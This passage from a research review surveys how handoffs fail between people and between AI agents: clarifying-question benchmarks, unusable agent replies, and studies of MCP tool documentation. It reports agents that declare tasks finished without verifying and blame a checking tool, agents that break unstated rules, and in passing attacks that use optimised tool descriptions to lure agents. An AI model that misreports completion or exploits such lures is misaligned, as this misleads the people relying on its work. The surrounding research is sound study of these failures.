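The two sides disagree more about the mental process than about the result. Both accept that speakers can adapt to a listener. If Keysar is right, the first draft of a brief will tend to contain the writer's private labels, so the writer should revise it with the reader's knowledge in mind. If Clark is right, the writer also lacks the reactions that would show which sentences need fixing. Of these experiments, the one with taped Lego instructions is closest to a brief, and the builders' errors suggest that losing those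 reactions matters a great deal.

### Messages down a chain of players

Directors in these tasks knew exactly what they wanted the matcher or builder to do, but an agent writing a continuation note often only partly understands its job. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied that situation with 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives in each, then wrote a message about each game for the next player. The next player read the message before playing, could see it during play, and could edit it afterwards before passing it on. Part of each player's bonus depended on how well the next player did.

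The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later place added about 1.5 levels on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average solo player after roughly the same number of lives, even though each new player in a chain had to start from the first level and solo players resumed at the level where they had died.

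The text also protected chains against weak players. A player might fail the first level just after a predecessor had beaten the whole game, but the message usually survived, and the next player often regained the lost progress immediately.

Messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Their length made no difference to the next player's success once the analysis controlled for content. Concrete statements about how the game worked or what to do were associated with better results, while reports of the writer's own experiences or confusion did not clearly help. Successful players wrote more of these concrete statements and edited the inherited text more heavily. These findings are correlations. The language model GPT-3 classified the sentences, and it agreed with human coders 78.5% of the time in a check.

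The solo players are an imperfect comparison because they came from an earlier study on a different recruitment site and had unlimited lives, which may have changed how they played. Players in the chains inherited a document they could edit, and Tessler and colleagues caution that messages written from scratch might not build up knowledge in the same way. Liu adapted the design for AI agents, giving each one life and a 300-character note, and found that the agents learned less in a chain than alone.

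### Shift changes in hospitals

Hospitals have trained people to hand over work and counted the errors before and after. The best-known programme is I-PASS, named after the five things a doctor covers for each patient when going off shift: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. Untrained doctors often cover the first three, but they seldom plan aloud for what might go wrong or have the receiver repeat the plan.

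In the final step, the read-back, the incoming doctor asks questions, summarises the handoff and restates the key actions, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. The outgoing doctor can then correct a misunderstanding before it affects the patient. The read-back restores the acceptance phase that a typical brief lacks.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covers 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. It compares errors in the six months before a handoff programme with errors in a six-month period after it, at the same time of year. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (injuries caused by an error) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.4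 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 minutes after it.

The study had no control group of hospitals without the programme, so something else could have lowered the error rate over the same period. Starmer and colleagues accept that their design can't establish the cause, but they argue that I-PASS is the most likely one, partly because handoffs improved over the same months while the rate of unpreventable injuries stayed about the same.

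Results varied by hospital. Handoffs improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the others, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. The two hospitals with the highest starting rates account for much of the overall improvement. Without them, the combined rate falls from 17.3 to 15.1, a drop of about 13%. Medication errors, which made up almost half the total at the start, hardly changed.

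The way incidents were measured adds some doubt about the results. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started. The two doctors who classified each incident did not know this, but they agreed only 70% of the time before discussing their differences.

It is also unclear how much the read-back contributed, because the hospitals adopted the memory aid together with a two-hour workshop, role-play, a computer module, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign. A doctor might have made fewer mistakes because a colleague repeated the plan, or because a supervisor was listening.

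Later results are mixed. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that adverse events fell by nearly half over three years in a study of a more varied group of hospitals. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but it found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections. Many other things affect whether a surgical patient returns to hospital, but a team that judged its handoffs only by whether they contained the right headings could easily overestimate their benefit.

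### From people to agents

The human experiments show how a handoff can fail, but not how often agents fail in those ways. Horton and Keysar's speakers got worse when they had to hurry, and it isn't obvious what hurrying would mean for a language model. Limiting how much it may write before answering might have a similar effect or no effect.

Early tests suggest that the parallels hold only in part for models. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested models that read text and images, including GPT-4o, on Schober and Clark's overhearer task. The models read transcripts of two people repeatedly matching the same cards. None improved consistently as they read more of the same pair's conversations. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the result is a poor guide to how well a current agent would follow a transcript.

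*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares newer model agents with people in another tangram game. The agents succeeded without forming the partner-specific agreements that human pairs form. If that holds more widely, an agent may lack the human habit of returning to a full description when a new partner arrives. It might never shorten its descriptions enough to cause trouble, or it might use shorthand like "batch B" with everyone.

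Some of the open questions are easier to answer with agents because researchers can repeat the same handoff, which hospitals can't do with a real shift change. For example, a researcher can give one brief to a hundred fresh copies of an agent, require a read-back from half of them, and count the mistakes in each group.

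## Tests of whether language models write for a reader who was not there

People who have agreed on a label for something with one partner tend to go back to a full description with a new partner. Researchers have tested whether language models make a similar adjustment when they write for someone who was not there for the earlier work, and whether they respond to unclear instructions with clarifying questions. The earliest of these tests compared models with people in conversation.

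### Models that presumed common ground

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations in which one person acted as a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They counted three signs of grounding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I understand". The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain any of these.

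Training may explain part of the gap. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between competing answers. Shaikh and colleagues found that this reduced grounding, perhaps because people judging a single answer prefer a finished one to a question. With a prompt meant to close the gap, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages, compared with 28% for people, but it still asked fewer clarifying questions than people.

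*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of people using chatbots. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2% of theirs, and users asked almost sixteen times as many follow-up questions as models did. The clarification figures are weaker evidence than they look, because users and assistants have different jobs. In one set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in about 2% of turns.

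Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a chatbot and 3% of their turns with a human assistant, although the tasks differed. The study also collected 1,740 real opening requests, some of which needed a clarifying question before an answer. Models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that didn't need a clarifying question and about 2% of those that did.

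### Whether a person can use an agent's reply

An agent that has worked alone for an hour has far more private context than a chatbot. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied whether the person who requested the work could understand the message such an agent sends when it returns, based only on their own messages, the files they had provided and the agent's earlier replies. A reply failed if it contained an information gap, was in the wrong language or did not answer the request.

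Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged each reply from the requester's position. It first listed the questions the requester would need answered to understand the reply, tying each to particular words. It then looked for the answers in the nearby text, the whole reply and the material the requester had seen. It had to quote a passage for every answer, so it couldn't substitute a plausible guess. Any question it couldn't answer with a quotation counted as an information gap.

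For example, one reply by Claude Opus 5 cited "R07" and "R09", the identifiers of two papers in the agent's literature search results. The requester had never seen these identifiers, and the reader model found nothing that identified the papers.

Jiang and colleagues checked the reader model against five people with research backgrounds, who labelled 300 replies, also without seeing the agent's work. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The reader model scored 0.60 against the majority of the five. Individual annotators scored between 0.57 and 0.68 against the majority of the other four, so the model did about as well as a person. It failed 171 of the 191 replies that the majority failed, but also 34 of the 109 that the majority passed, so its verdict on a single reply is less reliable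 than its average over many.

Eight models then each worked on four projects, such as changing the price of a subscription product. In each project, a scripted requester sent 15 messages over three sessions, which gave 480 replies. The models' standing instructions did not mention who would read the replies. The reader model marked 258 of the replies (54%) as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 30%, and Claude Opus 5 the highest, at 82%. The other six models ranged from 48% to 65%.

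### Where the unexplained names came from

Of the 258 failed replies, 222 had information gaps. Across all 258, 46% referred to material the requester had not seen, 42% used a label the agent had coined, such as "crn_hierbm25_L", 28% did not answer the request, and 24% left an established technical term unexplained. Many replies had more than one fault.

"Batch B" is the same kind of coined label, though the user had heard it before. Jiang and colleagues searched each agent's context for the earliest use of its labels. About 24% first appeared in a file the agent had written, 6% in its instructions to a tool, and 23% in project notes it had saved in an earlier session. An agent can therefore pick up private names from its own working notes and use them in messages to other people. But none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed replies contained a coined label, so an agent can do this work without passing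 on its private names.

Replies failed 70% of the time after three or more rounds of tool calls, compared with 40% after one or two rounds and 48% after none. Part of the increase is because the two models with the highest failure rates also used tools the most, but six of the eight models did worse after three or more rounds than after none. If the pattern also holds for subagents' reports, it matters because an orchestrator has the most reason to delegate the longest jobs.

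### What made the replies clearer

Jiang and colleagues took 256 points where an agent had written a reply, kept the work the same, and had the model write the reply again under different conditions. They also had a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite the original replies.

| How the reply was produced | Failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 52% | 1.41 |
| With a notice about what the user had seen | 50% | 1.34 |
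| With stated requirements for the reply | 43% | 1.07 |
| In a new conversation, from the record of the work | 47% | 1.37 |
| In a new conversation, from a list of results | 49% | 1.45 |
| In a new conversation, from the record, with the requirements | 42% | 1.16 |
| Rewritten by a second model under the requirements | 36% | 1.13 |

Under the requirements, the agent had to answer the latest message first, then give what it had done, the result, the next step and where to check the evidence. It also had to define any name the user had not seen. The notice stated only that the user had not seen the agent's tool calls, tool results or notes, and it made no measurable difference. Similarly, people still showed the curse of knowledge when they knew what others had not seen.

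The comparison between the notice and the requirements does not separate content from timing. The notice was in the system prompt, far from the reply in a long job, while the requirements came just before the model wrote and began by repeating the notice. No condition put the notice alone just before the reply, so some of the improvement may come from timing. However, the separate rewriting conditions suggest that the requirements themselves help.

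Starting a new conversation did not help significantly by itself, because the model still had the record of the work, including all its private names.

The second model reduced failures further. It had the full record, so it could replace a reference with what it referred to, such as changing the tool name "read_file" to "the file-viewing tool". Five people compared usual and rewritten replies at 83 points without knowing which was which. They failed the usual replies in 52% of judgements and the rewritten ones in 32%. People did not run the same check on the requirements alone. Neither remedy made the replies less accurate, according to another model that checked them against the record.

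More than a third of the rewritten replies still failed. In a further test, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote a usable reply under the requirements 52% of the time on a single attempt. With sixteen attempts, it produced at least one usable reply 97% of the time, but someone or something had to pick it out.

### When the reader is another agent

The intended reader in this experiment was a person, and an agent has some advantages. An orchestrator that can open a subagent's notes may find out what "R07" means in a few tool calls, and it can search a long record without getting tired. But the notes have to explain the label, and a name that the subagent coined while writing its report will not be in any file.

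A person who reads "R07" without an explanation usually notices that they don't understand it. The reader model also found such gaps, but its prompt told it to look for them. An agent told to finish a task may act on the most likely meaning. The 54% failure rate therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often handoffs between agents fail. In those handoffs, some gaps would do no harm because the agent would look up the answer, but gaps it didn't notice would do more harm.

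The messages also differ. The replies most resemble a subagent's report because their writer had finished some work, whereas an orchestrator may write a brief before much work has happened, when it has fewer private names that could end up in the text. Jiang and colleagues judged whether a requester could understand the reply. They did not judge whether misunderstanding it led to a wrong decision, which would matter more for an agent about to send notices to customers.

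Still, any reader's information gap depends on what that reader has seen. A developer could run the same test on a brief by giving a model only the subagent's starting context and asking which expressions it can't interpret. That would catch "batch B" and "the same way", but probably not the unmentioned restriction on legacy accounts.

### Two agents that can talk

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles that neither agent could solve alone. In one, an agent saw a sequence of four tangram figures and had to describe them to a partner who could place the figures but not see the sequence. In another, one agent saw a map and the other moved through it. In a third, each agent got a picture with different objects missing, and the pair had to find the differences. In the last, both agents saw the same grid, but one could place only crosses and the other only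 circles.

Pairs of language model agents solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. Their success rate ranged from 80% when comparing pictures to 34% with tangrams, where human pairs usually do well. The agents failed the rest even though they could exchange messages for up to 30 turns and ask each other anything.

GPT-4o also read the transcripts and listed 1,621 problems, which a clustering program sorted into six types. Grounding problems, meaning vague, ambiguous or redundant messages, made up 17.4%. Most of these came from the puzzles that required agents to describe what their partner couldn't see, with 42.6% from the picture comparison and 40.4% from the tangrams.

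Verification problems were twice as common, at 34.7% of the total. Agents lost track of the puzzle's state or declared it finished without checking. In one grid puzzle, the checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents agreed that the grids matched and blamed the tool. Agreement between two agents can therefore be poor evidence that either is right, which matters for any handoff that relies on the reader to confirm that it has understood.

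The frequency of a problem does not show how much harm it did. Verification problems appeared in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of failed ones, so pairs often recovered from them. Grounding problems appeared in 42% of successes and 63% of failures. The clearest difference was in feedback, which agents failed to use in 79% of failed conversations but only 22% of successful ones. The percentages also depend on the method, because the program had to divide the problems into three categories and split each in two.

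Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions aimed at all six problems. For example, they told the agents to describe objects by several features, confirm shared understanding and change strategy after two failures. The success rate rose to 70.5%. The agents received all the instructions together, so the experiment can't show which ones helped. GPT-4o is an old model, and current agents would probably solve more of these puzzles.

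### Whether agents ask about an unclear instruction

Even a badly written brief does little damage if the subagent notices the problem and asks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks. Each task had a full version and others in which the goal, the context (such as which input files to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in each of four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

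Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the full task.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Finished without breaking a rule | Estimate if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
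| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When nobody stated the rules, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. That result partly reflects the test's design, since the agents had tools that could reach forbidden data. Agents seldom asked about missing rules, so the writer has to state any binding restriction.

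The same models asked questions in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the unclear runs in three of the harnesses, but in 26.6% in the fourth. Other experiments also show that the setting matters. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user about office tasks, and GPT-5.2 used it in 87% of runs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a selection of the same tasks with a similar tool, and GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 79% and 23%.

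A vague detail may be more dangerous than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with words like "the file" often led agents to make confident, wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it could make them notice the gap. The AM-Bench estimates for goals are consistent with this. Answering the agents' questions would have recovered 24 points when the goal was missing but only 7 when it was ambiguous. A subagent that finds a folder called "batch_b", for example, may not check whether it is the right one.

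A wrong guess can also be hard to detect in the result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or the precise technical term from questions to three research agents. The agents often filled the gaps from their training without asking, and their answers met the original need less well. But the sources they cited supported their claims about as well as before. An orchestrator that checked only the citations in a subagent's report could miss that the subagent had answered a different question.

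### When an answer helps

When agents do ask, the answers can help a great deal. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three attempts when it had full instructions. When Pu and colleagues removed information, its success fell to 47%. With a tool for asking questions, it rose back to 78%.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with three to five gaps hidden in each task. An agent could discover many of them only by starting work, and it had to resolve every gap to succeed. On database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 91% of tasks with full information but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On software tasks, its success fell from 69% to 9%. It found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but often not every gap in a given task.

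When Trinh and colleagues let the same model read the database tasks and ask questions but not explore the data, it found only 11% of the gaps. A subagent that must ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss much of what it needs to know.

Missing information also helps agents less when it arrives late. Gulati and colleagues stopped agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves at set points. On short tool-use tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned the goal and 80% if they had it from the start. Supplying it a tenth of the way through gave 78%, but waiting until three tenths gave only 50%. Supplying missing inputs, such as the location of a file, helped less, but the benefit faded more slowly with delay. These figures come from 18 combinations of model and task for goals and 28 for inputs, so the exact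 cut-off points are uncertain.

In the paper's software repair tasks with a missing constraint, agents that learned the constraint nine tenths of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. These results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. A late correction can be worth sending, at least while the agent can still undo its work.

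These experiments support settling the goal before work starts and leaving the subagent a way to ask about other things later. Agents don't time their questions well on their own. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked any.

### What questions cost

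More questions do not always produce better work. On the tool-use tasks in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both improved by 32 percentage points. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When told the user was waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points, which is 142 fewer questions and a gain 8.9 points smaller.

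The most common fault in the questions was combining several questions into one, according to a language model that reviewed them. But this may be the sensible choice for a subagent that can send only one message.

Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose a training method that rewards both good timing and useful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It solved more tasks as a result, and the improvement carried over between database and software work.

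Most of these experiments used a simulated user who knew the answer. An orchestrator can answer a subagent's questions without taking a person's time, but it can do so reliably only if its own context contains the information. *AgentAsk* (2025) comes closer to this situation by placing a model between agents to clarify their messages. Average scores rose by about 3.3 to 3.5 points with a small model in that role and by 4.4 to 4.7 with GPT-5, so clarification between agents can help. But the tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and short programs, where the original question normally contains everything needed to answer it. They didn't test whether clarification can recover a restriction that only the orchestrator has seen.

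## Studies of tool documentation read by agents

An agent can't ask the person who wrote a tool description what it means, whereas a subagent can sometimes ask its orchestrator about an instruction. Thousands of tool descriptions are public, so researchers can count what is missing from them and measure what happens when someone adds it.

### How a description reaches the model

Most of this research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to outside services. A developer publishes a server, a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software includes a client, which sends the server a "tools/list" request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema (a structured list of the parameters and their data types), and the client adds them to the model's context.

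In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a tool as a name, a description, a schema and an implementation, which is the code that runs when the tool is called. The model receives the first three but not the code. If the description and the code disagree, the model can't detect it until a call goes wrong, and may not detect it even then.

Hasan and colleagues identified two roles that a tool description plays, specification and instruction. The description of Sequential Thinking, a tool that helps a model reason in steps, plays both. It defines nine parameters and includes instructions on how to think, such as to express uncertainty and ignore irrelevant information. A mistake in the specification can lead to a bad call, while a mistake in the instructions can lead the model to use the tool at the wrong time.

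### The missing dates

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a team that builds a finance assistant on a Yahoo Finance server. One of the server's tools fetches past share prices. Its description explains a parameter called "period", with values such as one month or ten years, and adds "Either Use period parameter or use start and end." It does not give the names of the start and end parameters or the date format.

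The assistant handles requests for the last month's prices well, so the team releases it. Then users ask questions like "What happened around last March?" The model can use "period", so it does, often choosing a range of several years. The tool returns far more data than the question needs, which makes the answers slow and expensive.

The calls succeed, so no error message alerts the team, and the team finds the cause only by reading the logs. It then switches to another version of the server, whose description names the parameters "start_date" and "end_date" and gives the format yyyy-mm-dd. The model starts requesting only the dates it needs. The example is an illustration without measurements, but it fits the earlier definition of a misreading because someone who knows the code and someone who doesn't would take the same words to mean different calls.

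### What real descriptions leave out

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 servers to find out how common such gaps are. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

| Defect | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Unstated limitations | 89.8% |
| Missing guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Unexplained parameters | 84.3% |
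| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56.0% |

Of the tool descriptions, 97.1% had at least one defect. The 23 servers from companies and other official bodies did not score significantly better than the 80 from the community. For example, PayPal's description of its invoice tool was just "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% figure partly reflects a strict standard. A description without good examples counts as defective, yet removing examples did no significant harm in the same study's experiments. The schema also gives the model the names and types of the parameters even if the description doesn't explain them. An unclear purpose is probably more serious, because the model then has little except the tool's name to indicate what the tool is for.

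Wang and colleagues compared tool descriptions with the underlying code on 10,831 servers, using data from March 2025. They had GPT-4o-mini look for and categorise mismatches, which gave 18 kinds of defect. The model found 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 that did not explain what the tool returns, 773 that omitted a side effect, and 572 that described behaviour the code didn't have. The counts depend on how well a small model read the code, but if they are roughly right, many descriptions contain errors that an agent can't detect by reading carefully. An agent may notice that a date format is missing, but it has no reason to suspect an undisclosed side effect.

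In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 research datasets to see what information it included. They identified 17 kinds of field. All 14 datasets gave each tool's name and function, and 12 described the input parameters. Only five described what the tool returns, and four gave usage examples. Two gave usage guidance, and two gave constraints on when an agent may call a tool. The datasets range from 13 to 16,464 tools, so these counts show how common a field is among datasets, not among tools.

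Limits on use were therefore among the most neglected items in two of the three surveys. The batch B brief had the same weakness.

### What fuller descriptions change

Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions to meet all their criteria. A one-line description doesn't show a tool's real limits, so the researchers also ran the tools on tasks that should succeed and tasks that should fail. For example, a request for a single day's share prices returned nothing, because the stock-price tool needs a start date and a later end date. The model used these results to add limits and examples to the descriptions.

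Four models then attempted 231 tasks in six domains, including finance, web search and 3D design.

| Model | Success, original descriptions | Success, fuller descriptions | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

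Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%. Across the 24 combinations of model and domain, success rose in 13 and fell in four (16.67%).

The gain in success is better supported than the increase in steps. For the first three models, the figures for the original descriptions come from an earlier paper, not new runs. The researchers ran both versions only with Qwen3-Next, which succeeded more often and took fewer steps on average with the rewrites. But Qwen3-Next has a smaller context window, so it received shorter rewrites without parameter explanations or examples. The largest fall in success, from 27.3% to 18.2% for GLM-4.5 on web search, may have another cause, because the new runs used a different search service.

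More text did not always help. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrites, and 67.5% with only the parts on purpose and usage. The usage guidance for the stock-price tool included the useful detail that the tool stops a day early, so the agent should set the end date one day later. But in the limitations section, the rewriting model had added a confusing remark about a "contradiction" that "requires disambiguation". On navigation tasks, GPT-4.1 did better with the full rewrites (31%) than with purpose and usage alone (20%). The samples are small, and the 10-point difference in finance amounts to four tasks out of 40.

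### How descriptions affect the choice of tool

Wang and colleagues tested how an agent chooses between several suitable tools. For each of ten servers, they wrote several descriptions, each good or poor in a particular respect. They kept the code the same and replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so that GPT-4o-mini had to choose by description. They used 100 requests for each server, ranging from "Read file." to a full explanation of the problem and the file's location.

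| Quality of the description | Chosen when poor | Chosen when good | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear function | 6.2% | 17.8% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 7.1% | 15.9% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 8.4% | 14.3% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 9.1% | 10.6% | 1.5 points |

A clear description of a tool's function helped most when the request was vague, adding 14.2 points for the briefest requests and 9.5 for the most detailed. Completeness helped more when the request was detailed, adding 3.6 points for the briefest requests and 8.3 for the most detailed. An orchestrator that writes a vague brief may therefore make its subagent more dependent on how clearly the documentation explains what each tool is for.

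In a second test, the researchers improved the description of one of five real servers that did the same job. GPT-4o-mini then chose that server over the other four 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Chance is an imperfect baseline because the model may already have preferred some of the servers. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models favour some equivalent tools over others.

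A model may also choose a tool because of its description even when another tool would do the job better. GPT-4o-mini could not see the code, so it could not check whether a description was accurate. It apparently preferred descriptions that looked accurate, and it might have chosen a false one with the same amount of detail just as often. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* also cites a study in which edits to descriptions increased a tool's use more than tenfold, and attacks that use optimised names and descriptions to attract agents.

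### The same field can help one model and hurt another

Lu and colleagues tested individual documentation fields on 26 office tools. They changed one field at a time, removing it if it was present and adding it if not. On average, a single change raised or lowered the success rate by 6.34 percentage points.

In data-analysis tasks, removing the label that marks a parameter as optional lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. In these tasks, 12 of the 17 fields did not affect all three models in the same direction. Some effects also reversed between tasks. For GPT-4o, adding a label for required parameters raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.61 points in email management. Some changes in other tests were under one point, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

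Adding constraints on when to call a tool had a more consistent effect, raising GPT-4o's success in data analysis, email and calendar tasks by 0.75 to 11.25 points. Constraints were one of the two fields that documentation authors included least often.

*MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built around personal applications, also found that more detailed tool guides improved performance by different amounts for different models. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* quotes OpenAI's advice to include examples, which comes with a warning that examples may hurt reasoning models.

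### DocsChisel: revising documentation after failures

An author who can't predict how a model will read a description can instead watch the model fail and revise the text. Lu and colleagues automated this process in a system called DocsChisel. It needs a particular agent, a set of tools, and tasks with known correct answers. For each tool, it works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with the original documentation, and the system keeps the failed traces, which are records of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, results and errors.
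2. A language model compares each failed trace with the correct answer and identifies the fields that may have caused the failure.
3. The model decides which fields to add, remove or refine.
4. It writes a new version, starting from the original each time so that repeated editing doesn't change the meaning.
5. The agent tries the tasks again. The system keeps the new version as a candidate only if it does at least as well as the original on a separate validation set, and it notes any tasks that used to succeed but now fail.

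The system runs up to five rounds and records which kinds of edit helped, so that it can apply them to related tools. It then selects the candidate with the highest validation score or, if several tie, the shortest of those tied.

The researchers tested DocsChisel on 74 tools, using 829 tasks not used during revision. They compared it with the original documentation and two earlier methods. EasyTool compresses documentation into a fixed template, while DRAFT tries each tool and revises its description according to the results. In relative terms, DocsChisel's average success rate was 95.89% higher than with the original documentation and 75.15% higher than with the earlier methods. Against the better of the two earlier methods in each setting, the relative gain was 46.11%.

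Relative gains can look large when few tasks succeeded at first. On data-analysis tasks, a GPT-4o agent using documentation revised by Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right tools for 93.75% of tasks but succeeded on only 56.25%. When GPT-4o revised the documentation instead, the agent succeeded on only 21.25%.

The revised documentation was not much longer, at 189 tokens per tool compared with 153. But revising the documentation for each tool took 12.65 minutes, compared with 2.26 for DRAFT and 0.23 for EasyTool. The revisions are also tailored to the agent whose mistakes prompted them, so another model might need a different version.

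### Training a model to rewrite descriptions

Running a new tool many times to improve its description may be expensive or unsafe. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to improve a description without running the tool. In one of their examples, a tool finds the year a scientific work appeared. An agent looking for Newton's law of universal gravitation enters "Law of Universal Gravitation", which is not the title of the work. When the description asks for the "full title", the agent enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

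The researchers ran an agent on tasks involving 991 tools and used its failures to write better tool descriptions. They then used these examples to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to produce the improved descriptions. Early in training, most examples included a summary of the agent's runs. Later, more of them had only the original description and schema, so the model had to learn which details usually matter.

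When a trained model rewrote the descriptions of tools it had not seen before, GPT-4.1's success rate as the agent on multi-step requests rose from 33.5% to 44.6%. A simpler method, prompting a model to follow general documentation guidelines, achieved 41.5%. On single-step requests, the simpler method did slightly better, with 61.6% compared with 60.7% for the trained model and 59.2% for the original descriptions. In these tests, the agent received the correct tool's result at each step even if it had chosen the wrong tool, so early mistakes did not affect later steps.

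The advantage was larger when the agent had to choose from many tools. In tests with up to 150 additional tools and no such corrections, the trained model's descriptions improved success by an average of 60.89% relative to the originals. On a film database, the method raised success from 49.5% to 74.9%. But on a standard test of function calling, the largest gain reported for Gemini 3 Pro was about 1.4 points, so better descriptions may add little where a strong model already does well.

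The method involves some guesswork. For a service that rates how walkable a place is, the model correctly inferred from the schema that latitude must lie between −90 and 90. Guo and colleagues warn that it may also invent limits the service does not impose. An invented limit could be hard to detect, because an agent that obeys it never makes the call that would disprove it.

### Learning how an undocumented tool works

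Some tools have no useful description to rewrite. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools with poor documentation from tools that are hard for anyone to describe, such as a search engine whose makers can't predict every result. The benchmark includes both kinds. In one part, the researchers removed the names and explanations of ordinary functions. In another, an agent plays chess by choosing between engines that suggest moves, without knowing each engine's strengths. In the third, it answers difficult questions using search tools that cover different, unlabelled collections.

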